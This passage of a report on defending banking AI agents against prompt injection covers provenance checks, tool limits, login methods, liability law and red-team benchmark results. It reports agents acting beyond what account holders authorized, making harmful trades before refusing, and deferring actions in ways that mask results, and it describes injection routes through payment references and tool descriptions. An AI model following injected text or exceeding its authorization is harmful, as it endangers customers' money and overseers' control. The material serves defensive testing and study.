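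Later designs apply the same concern to ordinary agents. *AgentCap* (2026) records which sources contained each value and refuses a call if an important value came only from untrusted text. The agent may therefore use a landlord's account number that the customer typed, even if the number also appears in an email. *ToolFence* can require that a value came from a particular tool during the current session. The bank could use this to accept a charge number only if the transaction tool had returned it.

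These checks can block legitimate actions, because legitimate values often come from outsiders. A new supplier's account number, for example, may appear only in the supplier's invoice. *AgentCap*'s rule would block payment of a genuine invoice as well as a forged one, unless the customer supplied the number herself or the bank had it on file.

CaMeL's planning model also can't write the steps for a request such as "do everything on this list" without reading the list. In tests by Ma and colleagues, rewritten attacks got past a filter most often on these requests, so a bank may be willing to go without such requests.

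Developers also have to label every source correctly. The mathematical proofs in *Agenra* assume that the system tracks where every value came from, that the labels are correct, and that the directory of approved recipients is reliable. If a developer marked the payee's name as trusted because customers type it, the proof would still be valid, but an attacker could reach the field through an invoice, as Positive Security did.

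### Whether strict rules make an agent useless

A bank that refuses everything unusual may end up with an agent that can do little more than a fixed set of actions. Siu and colleagues point out that the same instruction to delete a file may be an attack in one session and routine cleaning in another, so a defence that blocks it everywhere also blocks legitimate work. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the filter that deleted suspicious sentences also blocked legitimate work, and one agent completed far fewer tasks as a result.

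But those losses came from a defence that judged text. A check on each call leaves the model free to read a strange email, explain it and plan what to do, and intervenes only when the model tries to act. It can also take account of who is logged in and what the bank's records show. For the example agent, the rules might look like this:

| Tool | Rule outside the model | Effect on an honest customer |
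|---|---|---|
| Read transactions | Only the logged-in customer's | None |
| Read messages and documents | Only the logged-in customer's | None |
| Issue a refund | Duplicate charge on record, at most €200, 50 a day | Larger or later refunds wait for an employee |
| Add a payee | Customer confirms the name and account number in the app | A few seconds |
| Change the contact email | Customer confirms through the old address or the app | Days, if she has lost access to both |

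Two of the five tools work as before, and the customer with the duplicate charge gets her €45 back without triggering any of the restrictions, provided the day's allowance hasn't run out. If an action is refused, the agent can ask for the missing confirmation or pass the case to an employee.

The objection is stronger for an agent whose whole job is to act on outsiders' documents. A bookkeeping agent that pays 40 new suppliers a month would need 40 confirmations. The agent would save the work of typing in the payments, but someone would still have to check each account number with the supplier through another channel, such as a phone call. Careful companies already make this check when an employee enters the payment, because people were forging invoices long before language models existed.

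Employees under pressure to clear a backlog may loosen the rules. Stripe lets a company require a second person to approve changes to its approval rules, and a bank could require the same for any increase to the €200 limit.

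## Deciding how customers' own agents may log in

A bank can't build checks into a customer's own agent, because another company runs it. The agent may have read web pages and emails that the bank will never see, so the bank has to assume that some agents will have picked up an attacker's instructions. The bank can still decide how agents log in, which largely determines what an attacker can do through them.

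| Bank's choice | What an attacker who injects text can do through the agent | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside agents | Nothing in the account, if the bank recognizes the agent | Change the password, if the customer has shared it |
| Allow password login | Almost anything the customer can do online | Change the password and end open sessions |
| Allow read-only access | Read her data and send it elsewhere | Withdraw the permission |
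| Require a limited, revocable token | Misuse the permitted actions, up to their limits | Revoke the token |

Suppose a customer with $12,000 in her account wants an agent to pay three regular bills totaling $300 a month. The agent also reads her email, and a message from a stranger leads it to try to send him money. If the agent had her password, it could send him the full $12,000 unless a transfer limit or a confirmation step stopped it. If it had read-only access, it could send him only her data. If it had a token that permits payments totaling up to $300 a month to the three billers, it could pay a bill at the wrong time but couldn't pay the stranger.

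Read-only access can still lead to theft. A 2024 US data-sharing rule requires banks to share enough information for an outside company to start a payment, according to Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026), though a court has blocked the rule's enforcement. If an agent leaks an account number and the bank's routing number, a thief may be able to request a debit through another service. A bank can reduce this risk by supplying a substitute account number that works only for the approved company.

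### What a shared password hands over

An agent that logs in with a customer's password has her permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). If a payment goes wrong, investigators may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent sent it. Panelists quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks designed their fraud and identity checks for people.

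National Law Review also claims that password access defeats multi-factor authentication "by design", which is too strong. If the bank sends a code to the customer's phone before adding a payee, the agent has to wait until she passes it on. But an agent that can read her email or text messages may find the code itself.

A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' passwords, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. This claim can't account for agents that banks fail to detect. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal that a personal agent is acting for a customer. Banks could then apply separate rules to agents that identify themselves, but a hijacked agent would send the same signal, and a criminal's software could omit it.

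Blocking an agent's login doesn't secure the customer's password, because the agent's operator may still have it and the agent may submit it to a fake page, as models did in the CredLeakBench tests. A bank that recognizes an agent should therefore end the session and require the customer to choose a new password.

### The reports of October 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026, and banks began announcing restrictions the next month. On 22 October, Axios reported that large US banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts. It named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the banks dealing with the problem. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* adds Citigroup. Axios relied largely on unnamed sources, and the summaries of its report don't link particular incidents to particular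 banks.

Many of these agents were using shared passwords, against the banks' terms. Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, told CBS News that others appeared to do things nobody had authorized, such as calling a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. Mills said the agents were not hacking or draining accounts. A block on the website wouldn't stop an unauthorized call, so call-center staff also need a way to confirm what the customer wants.

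The banks responded differently, according to National Law Review, IBTimes UK and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

| Institution | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Doesn't let outside agents log in with customers' passwords | Chief executive and spokesperson |
| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions; permits limited read-only access through certain providers | Bank's statement |
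| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments | Chief executive |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorized agents; is building connections that can read data but not move money | Chief executive |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents | Unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | Permits agents at the customer's own risk; may block some of them | Published terms |

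Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, so its block appears to be a precaution. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses. The reports also don't show that prompt injection caused the unexpected actions. None of them describes what the agents had read beforehand, and an agent might phone a bank because it interpreted a vague instruction too freely.

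### Access without the password

With OAuth, the standard behind Drift's connections, the agent's app sends the customer to the bank's own login page. After she logs in, the bank shows her which company is requesting access, to which accounts and with what permissions. If she agrees, the bank sends the company a code to exchange for an access token with those permissions. The bank can recognize requests that use this token, and can revoke the token without changing her password.

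The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body, publishes a common technical standard for sharing account data so that companies don't have to build a different connection for each bank. In a newspaper column, Fong, a technology specialist in Hong Kong, argues that banks will keep treating outside agents as threats until revocable tokens replace shared passwords.

Customers who connect an app to their bank through an intermediary may give that intermediary their password. Muse, for example, can connect through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. According to Mother Jones, many users either give Plaid their bank login or approve the access through the bank's portal. Plaid does not receive the password in the second case.

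An OAuth token can also be too broad, as the Drift theft showed. Schwab plans to connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol, but IBTimes UK notes that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to restrict the permissions itself.

Another option is a separate account for the agent. According to American Banker, Robinhood's agentic accounts isolate the customer's funds, set limits and include a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk. If the customer with three bills put $300 in such an account each month, and the agent couldn't draw on her main account, a hijacked agent could lose only what was in the separate account.

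### The US open-banking rule

US banks currently have no enforceable federal duty to offer agents any of these connections. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to data about their financial products. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share that data for free with companies the customer authorizes. Bank trade groups sued the same day. A federal court in Kentucky later barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, finding that it probably exceeded the bureau's authority. The first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. An appeals court has paused the case while the CFPB revises the rule.

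The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026). The bureau had not published a final rule when National Law Review covered the subject in November. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB is moving to lift the ban on access fees. The bureau is also reconsidering who counts as a consumer's authorized representative, which could determine whether the company behind an agent qualifies.

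Even the 2024 rule wouldn't require a bank to accept transfers from an agent. It covers sharing the data needed to start a payment, but other rules cover the payment itself.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, limits what an agent can buy. It relies on mandates, statements the user signs digitally so that any change can be detected. An Intent Mandate records what the user wants, a Cart Mandate fixes the item, price and shipping details, and a Payment Mandate authorizes the payment. If an attacker raised the price after the user signed the Cart Mandate, the signature would become invalid.

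But a model helps choose the item before she signs. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They built an AP2 shopping system from four agents, all running Gemini-2.5-Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. They used only synthetic data.

| Condition | What the attacker controlled | Result in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
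| No attack | Nothing | No irrelevant product ranked first |
| Branded Whisper | A product description | The attacker's product ranked first in all 10 |
| Vault Whisper | Messages typed as a user | The system exposed another user's data in 2 |

In six of the Branded Whisper trials, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the attacker's product partly matched the request, so its top rank is weaker evidence. An attack counted as successful if the product ranked first, even without a sale. The user still had to approve the cart and could have rejected the shoes. If she accepted the top suggestion, her valid signature would cover a choice the attacker had steered.

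Debi and colleagues tested only purchases in which the user was present to approve each step. If an agent could finish a purchase while the user was away, the user would have no chance to notice that it had chosen the wrong product.

In the Vault Whisper trials, the attacker claimed to be someone else, and the system sometimes accepted the claim without checking it. This is horizontal privilege escalation, which a signature on a shopping cart doesn't prevent.

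With only ten trials, the true rate of data exposure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The researchers used one older model, one shopping request, attacks written by hand and a system they built themselves, so the percentages don't describe any commercial service.

### Who bears the loss

Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* warned that banks wouldn't have to repay customers if an agent did something wrong, because under laws such as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) the customers had handed over access voluntarily. That may be right in some cases but is too broad as a general rule.

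EFTA and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what a consumer can lose to an unauthorized transfer. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, summarizes the limits. A customer who reports the transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50, and one who reports it later but within 60 days loses at most $500. After 60 days there is no cap. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

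The caps generally don't apply if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made the transfer, even if that person exceeded her instructions. She could then lose all of an unwanted $2,000 transfer instead of $50. The exception ends once she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers, and it doesn't cover someone who got the login from her by fraud or robbery.

The Consumer Bankers Association leaves open whether giving an AI agent a login triggers the exception, and what happens if an attacker compromises the agent. Banks would benefit from a broad exception, so if their trade group doesn't call the question settled, it probably isn't. The paper seems to reverse one detail by saying that the exception doesn't apply when the customer benefits from the transfer. Under Regulation E, a transfer that benefits the customer isn't unauthorized in the first place.

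Several situations look different under these rules:

- If the agent misunderstands the customer and pays the wrong company, the bank has its best argument, because she gave the agent her login and it exceeded her instructions.
- If a stranger's text makes the agent pay him, the bank can make the same argument. The customer can reply that the stranger caused the transfer by deception and that she never gave him access.
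- If the agent leaks her password and a thief logs in himself, her claim is stronger, because she didn't give the thief her login.
- If the "agent" was a fake app built to collect passwords, the fraud rule should protect her. CFPB guidance from 2021 treats transfers as unauthorized when a thief tricked the customer into sharing her login.

Carelessness alone doesn't remove the caps either, because under the official commentary on Regulation E, a bank can't use a customer's negligence to increase her liability.

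Banks are trying to settle the matter by contract. Under Chase's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does, National Law Review reports. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). But EFTA doesn't allow an agreement to waive a consumer's rights under the act. A bank could argue that its terms only define what the customer authorized, while the customer could argue that they in effect waive those rights.

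A customer who tells her bank to stop an agent regains her protection against that agent's later transfers, but the bank may not be able to distinguish the agent's login from hers. National Law Review suggests that staff record the agent's name and provider, and that the bank be able to replace the customer's login details on request.

Regulation E generally doesn't cover domestic wires. Before its November update, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* bound customers to any wire order that passed the bank's security procedure, "even if the Order was not authorized by you". The procedure included a username and password, which an agent might have. For credit cards, federal law caps a cardholder's loss at $50 unless the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, which leaves much the same question about agents. The major card networks voluntarily promise cardholders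 no liability for unauthorized transactions.

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund most unauthorized payments promptly. If someone misuses a customer's login, the customer generally bears at most €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A court might consider it grossly negligent to share a password with an unlicensed agent. The directive also gives customers the right to start payments through licensed providers that identify themselves to the bank. A European bank therefore has less freedom to block an agent whose operator has such a license.

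### Restriction and the right to choose

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, called outside agents "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The bank can't inspect the agent or see what it has read, yet customers are likely to ask the bank for their money back if something goes wrong. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Apollo's chief economist warned that agents could move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The Paypers reported that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool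 for moving idle cash.

If the $12,000 in the earlier example earned 3.3% instead of 0.1%, the customer would receive $396 a year instead of $12. The security concerns are real regardless of whether banks stand to lose deposits, but a regulator should ask whether narrower limits would address them as well as a block.

David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that most of the reported activity came from customers using agents they had chosen and was "in no way cyberattacks". He thinks banks should support such agents but could limit them to read-only access, and he advises caution about giving them full access with a password. A columnist in TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* objects to banks deciding which services customers may use, but would still want an agent to ask permission before every action, which is close to Moynihan's position.

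The practical disagreement is over agents that make payments. If a bank gives agents read-only access, customers who want an agent to pay their bills may go back to sharing passwords, possibly with agents the bank doesn't recognize. A token limited to three billers and $300 a month would give those customers a safer alternative. To offer it, the bank would have to check each payment against the token's limits and give customers a screen where they can see and cancel every agent's permissions.

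## Testing the agent and reading the results

A bank can test its own agent by attacking it before connecting it to real accounts, though it can't test the agents its customers bring. The test should cover the whole agent, including its tools and the checks around them, because the same model can behave differently in different software.

### Running the test

The tester first lists the forbidden outcomes. For the example agent, these could be reading another customer's record, adding a payee the customer hasn't confirmed, changing her contact email without her approval, refunding a charge that wasn't a duplicate, and sending out a credential. Each outcome must be specific enough for software to check afterwards in the bank's records or outgoing messages, which rules out vague criteria such as "the agent behaves safely".

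Next, the tester places attacks in every field on the map of entry points, because a result for one field may not hold for another. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction in a software project's documentation files 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instruction placed elsewhere. If outsiders can influence five places in the example agent's context (payment references, payees' names, messages, documents and tool descriptions), pairing each place with each of the five forbidden outcomes gives 25 combinations, or 500 runs if each is tested 20 times. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the test bank, because a payee added in one run could make the next attack easier.

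The accounts hold fake money, and the fake credentials contain a unique marker. If the marker appears in an outgoing message, the test software records a leak. Outgoing requests should go to addresses that lead nowhere, so that a successful attack harms nobody.

For each run, the tester records whether the agent ignored the attack, refused it, attempted the forbidden action or completed it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, GPT-4o ignored 81.3% of the failed attacks, explicitly refused 0.7%, and tried to obey the other 18.0% without achieving the attacker's goal. An agent that ignores an attack may never have read it, so the tester should confirm that the text reached the model. The tester should also ask the agent directly to perform the forbidden action, to find out whether it can.

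Recording only completed actions can hide an agent's attempts at forbidden ones. A bank that did this in the ScopeGate tests would have seen a perfect result, even though the agents kept attempting the forbidden change.

Finally, the tester gives the agent ordinary tasks with and without attacks, because a low attack success rate can come from an agent that does very little. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero under its default instructions, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, so that its inaction would no longer hide how it responded to attacks.

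### From AgentDojo to attacks that adapt

Much of this method comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs, 144 of them in banking. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attacker's text sits where an outsider's text would naturally appear, and fixed code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether money moved.

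AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so results against them overstate how well filters such as PIGuard protect an agent. Tests of this kind also reveal little about models that score close to perfect, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached that point on the commonly used robustness tests.

AgentDojo has several successors. AgentDyn adds 60 harder user tasks and 560 attack cases, according to *PI-Hunter* (2026). In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues used rewritten attacks, which got through four of the five defences that had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks close to zero on GPT-4o-mini. The fifth, Progent, restricts the agent's tool calls instead of judging text. Researchers still use the 2024 banking tasks, but *SecPO* (October 2026) supplements them with adaptive attacks and a newer platform.

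### FinVault

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used financial regulatory cases to build 31 test scenarios, such as approving a loan or reviewing a cross-border transfer. The agents could change a simulated business database, and the software enforced permission rules and kept logs. The scenarios contained 107 vulnerabilities, such as a way around an authorization check. The researchers attacked each one with eight techniques, for 856 attacks, and added 107 harmless cases. The paper defines an attack as a user's request, so the results mainly concern direct injection, not text hidden in a payment reference.

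Five of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities breached at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The abstract gives 6.7% for the most robust system, which matches Haiku's row. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the most robust model had 20.56% of its vulnerabilities breached, but that figure is Sonnet's. The 57 successful attacks on Haiku breached 28 vulnerabilities, while the 63 on Sonnet breached 22, so Sonnet is the better choice against an attacker who will try every technique.

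Yang and colleagues attribute the low Claude rates partly to the models' habit of asking for clarification instead of carrying out an ambiguous request. FinVault doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks each agent finished, so a bank can't tell how much this caution reduced the agents' usefulness.

The paper also finds that insurance is the most vulnerable business line and credit is among the least vulnerable. However, its appendix lists an insurance-claims scenario and a money-laundering scenario under credit, so comparisons between business lines are doubtful.

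### The finance tests in DTap

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested agents in copies of more than 50 common services. Several of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security. The finance part, released in May, simulates a brokerage with email and payments. It has 200 ordinary tasks, 200 direct attacks by a malicious user, and 200 indirect attacks in which an outsider tries to mislead an honest user's agent.

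With GPT models on OpenAI's agent software, indirect attacks in tool descriptions succeeded 47–55% of the time. Attacks placed only in the environment, such as in web pages and news items, succeeded 1–4% of the time. Combining the two raised the rate to 51–79%. The researchers attribute the success of tool-description attacks to agents treating those descriptions as official documentation.

These rates don't account for how hard it is for an attacker to reach each field. Payment references are much easier to reach than tool descriptions, so a bank could face far more attempts through them and can't ignore a 1% success rate there.

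Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, had an indirect attack success rate of 0.6%, compared with 40.4% for GPT-5.2 and 60.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, each in its maker's agent software. Opus also completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks, so its low rate didn't come from failing to act. But the 0.6% is an average over 13 kinds of attack, with a rate of zero for twelve and 8.3% for the other. A single success in 12 tries would give 8.3%. If that is what happened, only one of the 200 attacks succeeded, and the true rate could plausibly be nearly 3%.

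The researchers developed the attacks against GPT-5.1 and then used the same attacks on every model. Opus resisted them, but an attacker who put the same effort into developing attacks against Opus might do better.

The results also suggest that a bank should test for altered transactions as well as account takeovers. Averaged over nine combinations of model and software, attacks that increased the quantity in a requested trade succeeded 40.7% of the time, while attempts to take over the whole portfolio succeeded 3.2% of the time. A trade with a changed quantity looks almost the same as the one the user wanted. For the example agent, tests should include both refunds with the wrong amount and attempts to empty an account.

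Some agents refused too late. GPT-5.4 resisted 139 of the direct attacks, but in 38.1% of those cases it made harmful tool calls, such as placing trades, before it stopped. It took an average of 3.1 harmful actions in each of these cases. For Opus 4.6, the share was 5.2%. A tester who read only the agent's final message would have recorded such cases as safe.

A model that performs poorly on ordinary tasks can still be vulnerable to attack. GPT-OSS-120B completed only 12.8% of the ordinary finance tasks but carried out 33.6% of the indirect attacks, probably because making one harmful trade is easier than completing a long task. The surrounding software also affected vulnerability. GPT-5.2's attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 26.2% when the researchers ran it in OpenClaw, another agent program.

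### Cheaper models and flagships

Banks often choose a cheaper model for routine work because that work involves many requests. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a comparison of 27 models, which counted an attempt when a model requested an unauthorized action or reproduced a marked secret. The 12 cheaper models had a mean attempt rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagships had a mean of 0.189. The test software blocked any real effect, so these aren't rates of successful theft.

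Individual models varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o-mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, but both groups contained models with high rates. The comparison gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and Mellafe Zuvic decided which models counted as cheap based on their price and suitability for heavy traffic. A bank should therefore test the model it plans to use rather than rely on its price group.

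The attacks in this comparison presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. In a separate set of tests, Mistral Large's attempt rate was 2.7% with a crude attack and 45.9% with this approach.

### What the newest system cards report

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol, published on 7 October 2026, which put its robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If robustness is the share of attacks that failed, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect result matters more for an agent that reads strangers' text, and a bank that quoted only the direct result would omit it.

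In August, OpenAI had reported a similar gap for GPT-5.6, using attacks from its automated attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The smaller drop in the indirect rate since then may reflect a better model, a different set of attacks, or both.

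Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A single try succeeded 0.2% of the time, TechFeed reports.

The protection may come from the product rather than the model. Anthropic found that attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 8.0% of the time in its Chrome extension without safeguards and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. A bank that builds its own agent on a model shouldn't assume it gets the same safeguards.

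Gray Swan also publishes its own comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026, an attack succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests and controls the findings, though it has also developed benchmarks with Nvidia.

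PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark that includes a bond portfolio analysis task, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model, so the claim was out of date by December.

### Why the rates can't be ranked together

The figures for Opus 4.6 (0.6%), Haiku 4.5 (6.7%) and the flagships (18.9%) each measure something different, so they can't be read as a ranking.

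| Test | Source of the attack | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| FinVault | The user's request | The agent triggers a planted vulnerability |
| DTap finance, indirect | Tool descriptions and outside content | The forbidden outcome occurs in the simulated services |
| 27-model comparison | Outside content | The model attempts a forbidden call or reproduces a marked secret |
| Gray Swan tracker | Content the agent processes | At least one of up to 15 attacks succeeds |

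If a model requests a payment to a thief and the software blocks it, the 27-model comparison counts the attack as a success, while DTap does not. Attack success rates for the same model can also vary widely with the setup. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

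Developers also test robustness and report the results differently. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one robustness score, 0.963, against attacks OpenAI already knew, while Anthropic tested four settings with an attacker that adapted to the model, according to VentureBeat. A developer may report a worse score because its test was harder.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks would rank the models in the same order. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, no better than chance, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. But the four benchmarks covered three kinds of risk, including harmful requests from users and agents that cut corners to reach a goal, so the result doesn't establish that two good tests of prompt injection would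 disagree.

A bank can still compare two models, or two versions of its agent, if it runs the same attacks on both and counts success the same way.

### What happens after 500 attempts

A low rate can still produce a theft if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

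If each attempt independently has a 0.6% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sending one-cent transfers to 500 customers would cost an attacker €5.

However, attempts are often not independent. Suppose 12% of the combinations of field and goal succeed 5% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 0.6%, but an attacker who picks one combination at random and tries it 500 times has only about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once, because he has probably picked one that never works. If he spreads the 500 attempts evenly over all the combinations, his chance is again about 95%.

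Published rates fit this pattern. The table compares the measured rate with the chance expected under independence. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the results above.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
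| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

In each case, assuming that tries are independent overestimates the risk, and the error grows with the number of tries. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than this assumption predicts, but the bank might block him after the tenth strange transfer. A tester should therefore measure success after 1, 10 and 100 tries instead of calculating it from a single-try rate.

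### What zero successes can prove

If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true rate may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

so p is about 3%. For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation. A bank that wants evidence of a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

If no attack succeeds in the 500 runs planned for the example agent, the tester could therefore put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the overall success rate. But each of the 25 combinations has only 20 runs, and zero successes in 20 is consistent with a true rate of 14%. The tester should do more runs of the combinations that attackers can reach easily and that would cost the bank most, such as a payment reference that adds a payee.

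The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a Claude Code setting that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Treating all 720 runs as independent would give an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. The researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a different, targeted attack, which worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

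Both results can be correct. Ten runs of one scenario mostly repeat the same experiment, and even 72 separate scenarios don't test an attack that none of them includes. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) therefore treats the success rate of handwritten attacks as a floor that a stronger attacker should exceed. It also argues that researchers who report high rates should release the attacks or the model that wrote them, so that others can repeat the test. A vendor could share either with a bank in confidence.

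### Evidence to require before approval

A reviewer should ask for the records of individual runs as well as the percentages.

| Evidence | Reason to require it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and safeguards | A result for the model alone may not apply to the bank's agent |
| Results for every outside field and forbidden outcome | An average can hide one field that fails often |
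| Attacks adapted to this agent, with results after 1, 10 and 100 tries | Fixed attacks can make a defence look perfect |
| Counts of attempted and completed actions, taken from system records | An agent may act first and refuse afterwards |
| Share of ordinary tasks completed, with and without attacks | An agent that does nothing is hard to exploit |
| Forbidden calls sent straight to the checks outside the model | The checks have to hold even if every injection works |
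| Who chose the attacks, ran the test and paid for it | A vendor may choose attacks its product already stops |

If the agent completes a forbidden action, the reviewer should withhold approval until the bank has fixed the cause and repeated the test. Attempts are harder to eliminate, and the bank might accept a rate of 2% if ordinary software blocked every attempt in the test and the daily refund limit capped the loss from any it later missed. When no such check exists, as with what the agent tells a customer, an attempt is a completed attack, so the bank has to judge the risk from the model's attempt rate alone.

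Approval should apply only to the tested version. The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, a tool or a tool's description, because an update can remove a protection, as Bankr's rewrite did.
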